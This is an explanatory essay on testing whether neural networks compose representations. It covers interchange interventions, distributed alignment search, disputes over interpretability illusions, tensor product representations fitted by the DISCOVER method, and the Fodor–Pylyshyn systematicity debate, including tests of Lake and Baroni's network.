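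Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this well, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer ÷ all swaps tested

Trained networks also tend to spread a variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding such variables. DAS rotates the network's vector, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates the vector back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. In a small network trained on the pairs task, DAS gave an IIA of 100%, although no grouping of individual neurons had matched the algorithm.

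### When the map does the computing

Nothing in the definition says that the map has to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a network matches every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different vectors at every layer.
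3. At every layer, each possible output has some vector that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, but they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

To see why the result is plausible, suppose a network has simply stored "1971" for Boyne's book. The network's vector for the book still identifies the title, so a complex enough map can compute from it that the author is Boyne. When a researcher replaces Boyne with Kafka, the map can translate the result into a different vector, one that makes the network output 1883. The network then behaves as if it had looked up Kafka's birth year, although the map supplied the link between Kafka and 1883.

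The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one with reversible neural networks. On the pairs task, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. Here the algorithm's intermediate variable was the order of the names. The maps matched this variable perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

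Untrained models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. Their results are also more worrying in practice than the theorem, because a researcher using such a map could report a perfect match in a model that can't do the task.

This objection applies less to most of the swaps described earlier, because replacing a whole vector with one from another run involves no learned map, and replacing a few directions involves only a linear one.

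### Restricting and testing the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Later layers begin by multiplying the vector by a matrix, so they can easily use whatever a linear map finds. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's progress on the task, but it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear result is the better guide.

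Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a more general reason for restricting the map. They argue that researchers should prefer the most concise explanation among those that are equally faithful to the network's parts. This helps, but several incompatible explanations can be equally concise.

Researchers can also respond by testing the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. Their maps had generalized to test data in the main experiments, so testing on randomly held-out examples isn't enough. For the Boyne question, researchers should fit the map on some authors and test it on others.

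Geiger and colleagues' answer centers on generalization. They accept the theorem, and even that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map does give control over the output. But they argue that not every such match explains much, because a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. A child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A map tailored to the old inputs gives no basis for such a prediction.

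This answer is convincing, but it is a major concession. A high IIA no longer shows by itself that a network composes. The claim that the network does so also depends on how well the proposed algorithm predicts behaviour outside the data used to find it.

Researchers can also check a result by randomizing the network's weights and repeating the whole analysis. The eight-layer maps would fail this check, because they score as well before training as after it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an equivalent check in brain imaging. A 2009 study put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

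Researchers can also test narrower questions by randomizing a single block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained copy. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such comparisons a low bar, because even when a finding passes, another explanation may fit equally well.

### The dispute over dormant paths

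Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third unit both varies with the input and affects the output.

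Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value from a run on 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds 1, so the swap did not replace the stored number, although the output makes it seem that way. The output changed because the difference between the two runs in the disconnected first unit activated the dormant second unit.

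Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, then swapped it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They also removed the part of each direction in the nullspace, which the weights applied to the vector turn into zero.

| What they replaced | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
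|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, nullspace part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, nullspace part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Removing a part that should have been irrelevant eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect.

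Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the obviously correct direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing its nullspace part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along what remains raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction therefore keeps 20% of its effect, so the test counts it as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the labels in this toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden units can exchange their roles.

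Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, rather than as a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reject that design because the direction can overfit, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

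The first row of the table is the best evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view. If the MLP carried the order of the names, replacing its whole activation should have moved the model towards the other name, but it moved the model away from it. Wu and colleagues are right that the nullspace test can't settle the matter alone. The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since Wu and colleagues also found the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of about 70%.

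### Missing a variable that is there

A failed search can also mislead, because the logit lens detects only information that aligns with the model's output vocabulary. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore used a second readout.

A network may also store a variable in a form that no linear tool can read well. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Geiger and colleagues call these layered codes "onion" representations, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

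Searching one part at a time can miss a variable that several parts carry together. When Wu and colleagues searched the attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 individually, every head had an IIA of 0% for the order of the names, but the heads' combined output had an IIA of about 48%.

Ablation has a similar weakness because other parts may compensate for the one removed, which researchers call the hydra effect. This happened in the small network that Tang and colleagues traced.

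Using a more powerful tool to avoid such misses brings back the original problem. In the small network trained on the pairs task, the linear maps of Sutter and colleagues did much worse in the third layer, while the nonlinear ones were nearly perfect in every layer. The third layer may store the variables in a nonlinear form, or the nonlinear map may compute them itself. We can't tell which from the IIA alone.

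### A checklist for claims of composition

The list includes the last check because Li and Subramani compared two circuit-finding methods and found that they identified largely different parts as the circuit for the same task.

| Check | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Test combinations that are absent from training and have a new overall effect | Mistaking lookup, or a match with a familiar combination, for composition |
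| Replace the intermediate variable and predict the exact new answer | Mistaking an unused by-product for a step in the computation |
| Take the replacement from a question with a different second step | Moving a finished answer from one run to another |
| Use no learned map, or the simplest one that works | Crediting the network with the map's computation |
| Fit the map on some names or values and test it on others | Overfitting the map |
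| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network, and ablate random parts of the same number and type | Accepting a result that the method would produce anyway |
| Compare a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole component | Activating a dormant path |
| Try a second readout and ablate parts in groups before calling a variable absent | Missing an unreadable variable or one with backups |
| Look for the circuit with a second method | Mistaking a product of the search method for a fact about the network |

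## Testing whether a network's vectors encode symbol structures

Most of the interventions described so far replaced one variable, such as an author, a sum or a label. A sentence or a line of code has many parts, and its meaning depends on how they are arranged. Can one vector represent such an arrangement, and do trained networks build their vectors from the parts in a regular way? Smolensky (1990) answered the first question in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* by showing how to turn any structure of symbols into a vector. He was responding to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks can't represent such structures adequately.

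### Multiplying words by positions

Smolensky treats a structure as a set of fillers (its elements), each paired with a role (the position it occupies). In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" has the role of object. To keep the example small, leave out the verb and use these vectors:

cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1)

subject = (1, 0), object = (0, 1)

Adding the vectors for the two animals gives (1, 1), whichever animal does the chasing. Adding the vectors for the two roles as well gives (2, 2) in both cases, so we can't tell from the sum which animal is chasing. The additive labels that Feng and Steinhardt found avoid this problem because each word has its own vector.

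A tensor product representation multiplies each filler by its role before adding. The tensor product, written ⊗, is a grid of every number in the first vector times every number in the second. With a semicolon between rows, the two sentences become:

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The grids now differ. Multiplying a grid by a role's vector, a step called unbinding, shows which filler has that role. For "dogs chase cats", multiplying by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the subject is dogs. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives (1, 0), so the object is cats.

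Unbinding is this simple because the role vectors are at right angles. If the object role were (0.6, 0.8), "cats chase dogs" would be [1 0; 0.6 0.8], and multiplying by the subject role would give (1, 0.6), which is cats with some dogs mixed in. Smolensky proved that unbinding can still be exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. To recover the subject, the multiplier must then have a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that multiplier is (1, −0.75), which gives (1, 0), or cats alone. The drawback is that the role vectors need at least as many dimensions as the structure has roles.

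### Fitting the formula to a trained network

Smolensky offered these representations as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn them anyway. Their method, DISCOVER, extends one that McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. For a network that reverses lists of letters, it works like this:

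1. One half of the network, the encoder, turns a list such as Q M Z into a vector. The other half, the decoder, uses the vector to write Z M Q.
2. The researchers guess which roles the encoder uses. For example, Q might be first, M second and Z third.
3. They learn a vector f for each letter and r for each role, together with a matrix W and a vector b, so that the formula W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b comes as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
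4. They give the formula's vectors to the original decoder, without retraining it, and count how often it still writes the right list.

The formula includes W and b because a network could hold the same structure in a stretched, rotated or shifted form. The formula is still restrictive, unlike the nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues, which could fit anything. With left-to-right roles, for instance, changing the first letter from Q to V must change the vector by the same amount whatever letters follow.

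### Lists in small networks

McCoy and colleagues applied DISCOVER to multi-layer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. An ordinary transformer has a separate vector for each letter, so they also built one whose decoder could read only the first position. This forced the encoder to pack the whole list into one vector.

The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends, such as "first from the left and fourth from the right". With these bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other, the single-vector transformer on reversal. Giving every letter the same role, which records the letters but not their order, worked badly throughout. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours also did worse than bidirectional roles, although there were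 729 neighbour roles and only 21 bidirectional ones, so the good fits didn't come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

The fit was weaker when the networks had to sort letters alphabetically. The original order doesn't matter for this task, and a scheme that ignored it fitted fairly well. But no scheme exceeded 87.1% for the ordinary transformer or 93.5% for the recurrent network. In the 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues also found a recurrent network that none of their schemes fitted. It read lists in both directions and reproduced only 83% of them, so it may never have learned a reliable way to represent order. Structured roles approximated four sentence encoders of that period hardly better than an unordered set of words did.

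### Sentences and tasks in language models

The vector at a sentence's final full stop can contain information from everything before it, although a language model doesn't normally put a sentence into a single vector. McCoy and colleagues studied the full-stop vector in seven models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, at five depths in each. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from the real vectors, then gave the decoder the formula's vectors instead.

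For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", subject, verb and object roles allowed perfect reconstruction. For lists of nouns, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. Bidirectional roles also did best on more complex sentences, where they were clearly better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained the decoder to write out a grammatical analysis.

On the complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the formula than with the vectors it was trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. The researchers think the model has this structure in a noisy form and the formula cleans it up. That is plausible, but the formula also starts from the actual words and positions, so it can restore information that the full stop's vector has partly lost.

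These tests depend on a new decoder, so they don't show that the language model itself uses the structure. To test whether it does, the researchers ran GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting a sentence: making it passive, changing its tense and turning it into a question. They replaced the model's vectors in all 25 layers, at every input position where the vectors differed between problems, and had the model answer from the replacements.

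The best scheme assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combined a token's grammatical position with that of the token whose vector contained it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain "spy" with a role meaning "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". With these roles, average accuracy on every task was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own, which was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the rest. Bidirectional roles did nearly as well on the sentence tasks, so the fit alone doesn't establish that the model uses grammatical positions there.

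### Moving "clever" to another noun

If a vector really is a sum of filler-role terms, researchers should be able to change one term and leave the rest alone. To turn "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", they would use:

new vector = old vector − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

The old vector comes from the model, and the other two terms come from the fitted formula. In GPT-OSS-20b, later tokens also carry information about "clever", so McCoy and colleagues made a matching change at each of those tokens in every layer. The model should then answer as if it had read the second sentence.

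They tried 31 kinds of edit, which worked 90.3% of the time on average. When the task was to change the tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded in 98.0% of cases, and moving a whole prepositional phrase succeeded in 89.2%. Other edits replaced a filler. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

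Changing only a word's vector was usually almost enough to replace the word, but it worked much less well for moving one. The model seems to store a word's identity mainly in that word's vector and to spread information about its place in the structure over later tokens.

The edits might still have moved "clever" to a different numbered place in the sentence instead of a different grammatical role. To check, the researchers compared two sentences:

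- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" next to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. But in the first sentence, it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second, from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other.

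Edits succeeded 94–100% of the time on the type of sentence they were made for. On the other type, they succeeded at most 7% of the time when the sentences contained prepositional phrases, as here, but up to 61% of the time when they contained relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops". GPT-OSS-20b therefore represents grammatical position, but not always separately from word order.

### Pairs left out of the fit

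Even a perfect fit might not show that the network combines fillers with roles. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, W can assign an arbitrary vector to every pair. The vectors for "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" could then have nothing in common, and the formula would just be a lookup table of pairs.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, along with other nouns as subjects. The formula then had to produce a vector for a sentence with "scientist" as its subject. It can do this only if the network represents the new pair the same way it represents the others, by combining something general about the word with something general about the position.

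This makes the test more direct evidence of composition than the original fit. A control experiment confirmed the difference with two encoders, one that used tensor products and one that had an unrelated random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both well on pairs it had seen, but predicted the withheld pairs only for the tensor-product encoder.

They compared their results with a demanding baseline, the accuracy of randomly ordering the letters in withheld positions when the letters themselves are known. Three such letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a random order would be right one time in six. For n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

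DISCOVER beat this baseline for almost all the networks, including all seven language models. The main exceptions were the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic. With two withheld pairs, arithmetic accuracy was 43% on the examples used to tune the method, below the baseline of 50%.

For the language models' full-stop vectors, success depended on a penalty that pushed the formula to use fewer dimensions. In tuning runs on three models, accuracy with five withheld pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The penalty is reasonable because extra dimensions can let the formula store a table of arbitrary pairs. But because the result depends so heavily on the penalty, failure on withheld pairs could come from the fitting procedure rather than the network.

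### What a good fit leaves open

The researchers choose the fillers and roles, and some of their schemes contain a lot of knowledge about the task. The one for Python programs has 3,771 roles, which record details such as which function or list a token belongs to. McCoy and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose the roles themselves so they could study how networks represent structure without also having to discover what the networks represent. They point to a 2020 version of the method, by Paul Soulos and colleagues, that learned the roles itself. They also note that the best scheme for syllogisms had fewer roles than its closest rival (1,772 against 1,956).

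A formula can also fit well when it includes information the network doesn't use. Bidirectional roles would fit a network that counts only from the left, because the other half of each role could have no effect on the formula's output. Several other proposals for encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of the fitted formula, so a good fit doesn't show which one the network uses. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the networks use some member of this family of encodings, which combine fillers with roles by multiplication and then add the results.

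Even a formula that preserves behaviour may leave out much of the vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted similar formulas to simple sentences. These formulas explained more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to represent whole sentences. For ordinary language models, the researchers report only that the figure was above 60%. The unexplained variation could be noise or information unnecessary for their tests.

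Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted formulas to build probes for the subject, verb and object. These probes shared the same word vectors across all three roles but did about as well as probes trained separately for each role. This supports the idea that the network represents a word in a related way in different positions.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found similar regularity in a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. They treated the 64 squares as roles and the states "empty", "current player" and "opponent" as fillers. Their probe read the board with 99% accuracy, using 56,582 adjustable numbers compared with 98,304 for ordinary linear probes. Much of this reduction is unsurprising, because two directions per square are enough to distinguish three states. Editing the model's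 representation of the board through either kind of probe changed its predicted legal moves almost exactly as intended, so successful edits alone don't show that tensor products are the better description.

DISCOVER also doesn't explain how a network produces its vectors or how later parts use them. For 7 + −6 × 3, for example, the formula has a separate term for each symbol but none for −6 and 3 together, so GPT-OSS-20b probably does most of the multiplication after the positions that the researchers replaced. McCoy and colleagues say they are studying the form of the representations and leave the processing to future work. Their edits do show that the processing depends on what the formula describes.

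The withheld pairs were missing only from the fit, and may have appeared many times in the networks' training data. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organize the vectors only for combinations in the training data. They compare this to older word vectors, in which king − man + woman came close to queen. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have put its vector in the right place, however regular the other vectors were.

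## Judging whether the findings show classical constituents

McCoy and colleagues could move "clever" from one noun to another by editing a language model's vectors, which looks a lot like moving a symbol. Fodor and Pylyshyn set the usual standard for what counts as a symbol structure in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that thinking operates on symbol structures, so a neural network can explain the mind only by showing how the brain implements those structures. They called theories with such structures Classical and the network-based alternative Connectionist.

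### What Fodor and Pylyshyn required

Two claims define a Classical theory. The first is that complex mental representations are built from simpler ones, and that the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes act on representations according to their form. For example, a rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works whatever P and Q stand for.

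Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that can infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The Connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another node labelled "A". The expression "A and B" on the tape contains an "A", but in the Connectionist machine only the node's label does. The node itself has no meaningful parts, and the Connectionist machine would work the same way if someone changed the labels.

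The "A" on the tape is a constituent because it has its own meaning and is present whenever the whole expression is. Spreading a node over many neurons doesn't give it constituents, because the individual neurons may not represent anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn also required constituents to have physical counterparts that cause the system's behaviour, so a system doesn't qualify just because an observer can describe it in symbols.

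### Allowing systematicity and explaining it

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a huge phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, but no native speaker is like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected most animals to be systematic too. An animal would be "aRb sighted but bRa blind" if it could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but could not learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

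Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could be systematic but could just as easily not be, so Connectionism doesn't explain why minds always are. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list, but if every speaker of the language has all four, the list doesn't explain why no speaker has only three.

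There are 15 ways to choose one or more of the four sentences, and a list can hold any of them. Suppose instead that a sentence consists of a term, R and a term, with both terms drawn from the same set. If the set contains only a, the language is aRa, if it contains only b, the language is bRb, and if it contains both, the language has all four sentences. The rule therefore allows only three languages, none of which has aRb without bRa.

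The explanation depends on using the same set of terms in both positions. If each position can have its own set, the rule allows nine languages, including one that contains only aRb. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that someone could design a symbolic system with such gaps, but reply that it would need a more complicated rule, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation rely on a preference for simple rules as well as on constituents.

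Goodale and Mascarenhas also accept that a mind might physically store the four sentences as a list, as long as a symbolic analysis explains why the list is complete. Their standard is more lenient than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, under which a mind that worked from such a list would not be Classical.

### The exchange over tensor products

Smolensky agreed that systematicity needs an explanation. He offered a network-based one using tensor products, which represent a sentence as a sum of terms for words in their roles.

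Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that these terms are not constituents. A Classical machine writes the parts of a complex expression whenever it writes the expression, but a network that holds a sum physically contains only the sum, just as a memory cell that holds 7 doesn't also hold a 3 and a 4. They argued that the terms can't cause anything because they aren't physically there.

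They are right that the parts are not stored separately, but it doesn't follow that the parts have no effects. Suppose a later unit reads the sum v₁ + v₂ using weights u. It receives

u · (v₁ + v₂) = u · v₁ + u · v₂

If u · v₂ = 0, the unit responds only to v₁, even though no part of the network stores v₁ separately. A sum can be divided in many ways, but the weights determine which division affects the rest of the network. Similarly, a tuning fork can respond to one note in a chord, although the air pressure at the fork has only one value at any moment.

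Fodor and McLaughlin's other argument is harder to answer. They said Smolensky had to explain why systematicity is a law of cognition, not just show that a network can be systematic. A designer can build a network that represents both aRb and bRa, or one that represents only aRb. Tensor products reduce this freedom, because any word's vector can be multiplied by any position's vector. But networks in general don't have to use tensor products. The same objection applies to a symbolic system with a separate set of terms for each position, so both sides need a reason to expect the simpler design.

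The philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned whether the parts need to be present at all. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as a written sentence contains words. In functional compositionality, there only has to be a reliable general method for building the whole from its parts and getting them back. Gödel numbering is an example. Let a be 1, b be 2 and R be 3, and use these as powers of the first three primes:

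aRb = 2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 1,350

bRa = 2² × 3³ × 5¹ = 540

Anyone can recover the symbols by factoring the number, but 540 doesn't contain them in the way that "bRa" does.

Van Gelder's distinction shows that information about structure can exist without Classical constituents, but not how a system could use that information. If a network had to extract the parts before every operation, it would again be processing constituents.

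In 1990, David Chalmers trained one network to compress sentences into vectors. He trained a second to turn the vector for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", directly into the vector for its passive form, without first extracting the words. The second network also converted sentences it hadn't seen in training, though the system did worse when the first network hadn't seen them either.

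Tensor products show how this is possible. With the number grids used earlier, one multiplication turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats":

[1 0; 0 1] × [0 1; 1 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The same multiplication swaps the subject and object whichever words fill those roles, so it responds to form without extracting either word. Chalmers's result is therefore good evidence against the idea that form-sensitive processing needs separately stored parts. It doesn't meet the demand for a law, because he chose training sentences that covered the patterns evenly.

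None of this ended the dispute. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the Classical view had conceded in print that Connectionists had explained systematicity without Classical machinery. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, however, defends Smolensky's claim that a network can account for systematicity without implementing a Classical system.

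### Comparing the findings with the criteria

In the 1990s, the argument was mostly about networks designed to demonstrate a point, but researchers can now examine networks that learned their own representations.

| Criterion | Evidence that networks meet it | Evidence that they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can recover the parts | McCoy and colleagues rebuilt vectors from words and roles, including most pairs left out of the fit | Tang and colleagues found no stored function in their small transformer, although it applied the function correctly |
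| The parts affect behaviour | Wu and colleagues changed a variable's value by replacing only the components for numbers | About 10% of McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS-20b failed |
| Processing responds to form | Exoo and colleagues found one adder that served both numbers and variables | Tang and colleagues' network failed when the function symbol came first |
| Something explains the systematicity | Some studies show which training data and designs lead to general mechanisms | Networks often learn a fact but can't use it as the second step of a chain |

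A test by McCoy and colleagues strengthens the evidence for recoverable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that a network could represent "John loves the girl" with one indivisible feature for John as the lover and another for the girl as the loved one. These features would have nothing in common with those for "The girl loves John", so they would not explain systematicity. McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fit and tested on them, and for most of the networks they studied, the results count against such features.

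Transformers also meet the requirement for separate parts more fully than Smolensky's single vector did, because each word in a prompt has its own vector. But information about a word's place in the structure spreads to later positions, so a transformer stores some parts separately and others only within sums of vectors.

The successful edits count against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that parts within a sum can't cause anything. A defender of the Classical view could reply that the researchers changed the whole vector and only described the change as an edit to one part. But that description predicted the results of 31 kinds of edit, which would be very unlikely if the parts had no role in the processing.

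The findings show form-sensitive processing, but not consistently. The network that Wu and colleagues trained follows references between arbitrary variables, yet it still uses a shortcut when the answer is on line 1. Its limit of four assignments per chain does not by itself rule out classical constituents, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for failures on longer problems of the same type. But they expected that a Classical machine could handle longer problems if it were given more memory, with no change to the machine itself, whereas a transformer that passes a value to a later layer at each step would need more layers.

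Trained networks fit the Classical picture least well on systematicity. For part of its training, the network that Exoo and colleagues studied could solve 14 + b but not b + 14, which is almost exactly the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds never have. That network later learned to solve both, but other networks never learned to use isolated facts as second steps.

Research on grokking suggests a possible explanation for the successes. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours general circuits over memorized answers. If it also favours general ways of combining words and roles, systematicity would be a predictable result of training rather than an accident. But this would explain systematicity only in networks with suitable data and training, and nobody has shown that it accounts for systematicity in large language models.

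### Testing Lake and Baroni's answer

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a neural network. They trained it on the kind of task that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri later studied, in which each prompt has its own small language and the answer is a row of coloured discs. The network was about as accurate as people who did the same task, and Lake and Baroni described one version as perfectly systematic.

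Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this version on 100 new, randomly generated queries. They kept Lake and Baroni's examples and the three functions in their main test. "Thrice" repeats a colour three times, "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "after" reverses the order of two phrases. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so the network had to work out how to combine it with the functions. The researchers tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

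The researchers looked more closely at one query, which reads "red surround blue after blue thrice" if blue is the colour that appeared only by itself. The correct answer is then blue blue blue red blue red. The network answered correctly in 46% of cases, or 64% when the researchers shuffled the order of the examples. Accepting another plausible way of grouping the words raises these figures to 70% and 86%.

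Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the network had succeeded on a very similar query, "blue surround blue after blue thrice". They compare this to understanding one sentence about Ann, Bill and Claire but not another with the names in different places. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the answer to the easier query is six blues however the words are grouped or ordered, so the network could get it right just by counting. The 25 queries it always got wrong are better evidence of a problem.

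The choice of colours also affected accuracy, although it should have been irrelevant. With the examples in a fixed order, accuracy on queries like "red surround blue" was 62% when the colour that appeared only by itself was green and 16% when it was yellow.

The clearest failures came when Goodale and Mascarenhas changed what "thrice" meant. In training, every function had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn from examples that a word meant "repeat five times", but not "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". It failed outside the familiar range even when it only had to copy the answer from the prompt. The researchers then trained new versions of the network, including one that never saw functions producing four discs. It couldn't reliably learn those functions from examples, although it had been trained on functions producing both fewer and more discs.

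Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found related problems. If the specific words and colours are ignored, 179 of the 200 validation prompts used a combination of functions that had already occurred in training. The network may therefore have recognized many of the combinations and needed only to work out the new labels. In another version of the network, accuracy on the worst three prompts was 41%, 52% and 54%. On the lowest-scoring prompt, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times", although the examples distinguished them.

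These results are strong evidence that Lake and Baroni's network is not perfectly systematic, but they don't support Goodale and Mascarenhas's broader conclusion that current neural networks in general fail to behave systematically. The network was small, with a fixed vocabulary of only a few invented words and colours. Lake and Baroni reported that GPT-4 scored 58% on their task, but much stronger models have appeared since. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't test people on their new queries. They are probably right that people would have no trouble with "repeat nine times", but it is less obvious that people would do well on all the random queries.

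### What the two sides still disagree about

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists think networks let us do without symbols in theories of the mind. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems and would match them exactly only in an ideal limit.

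McCoy and colleagues point out that their edits work about 90% of the time, which is too often for the symbols to be irrelevant but not often enough for a true symbol system. However, some of the failures may come from errors in the fitted formula rather than from the network. A cleaner test would be to improve the formula and see whether the failures disappear. McCoy and colleagues also suggest that departures from exact symbols could be useful, for example by helping a network combine strict rules with looser statistical patterns.

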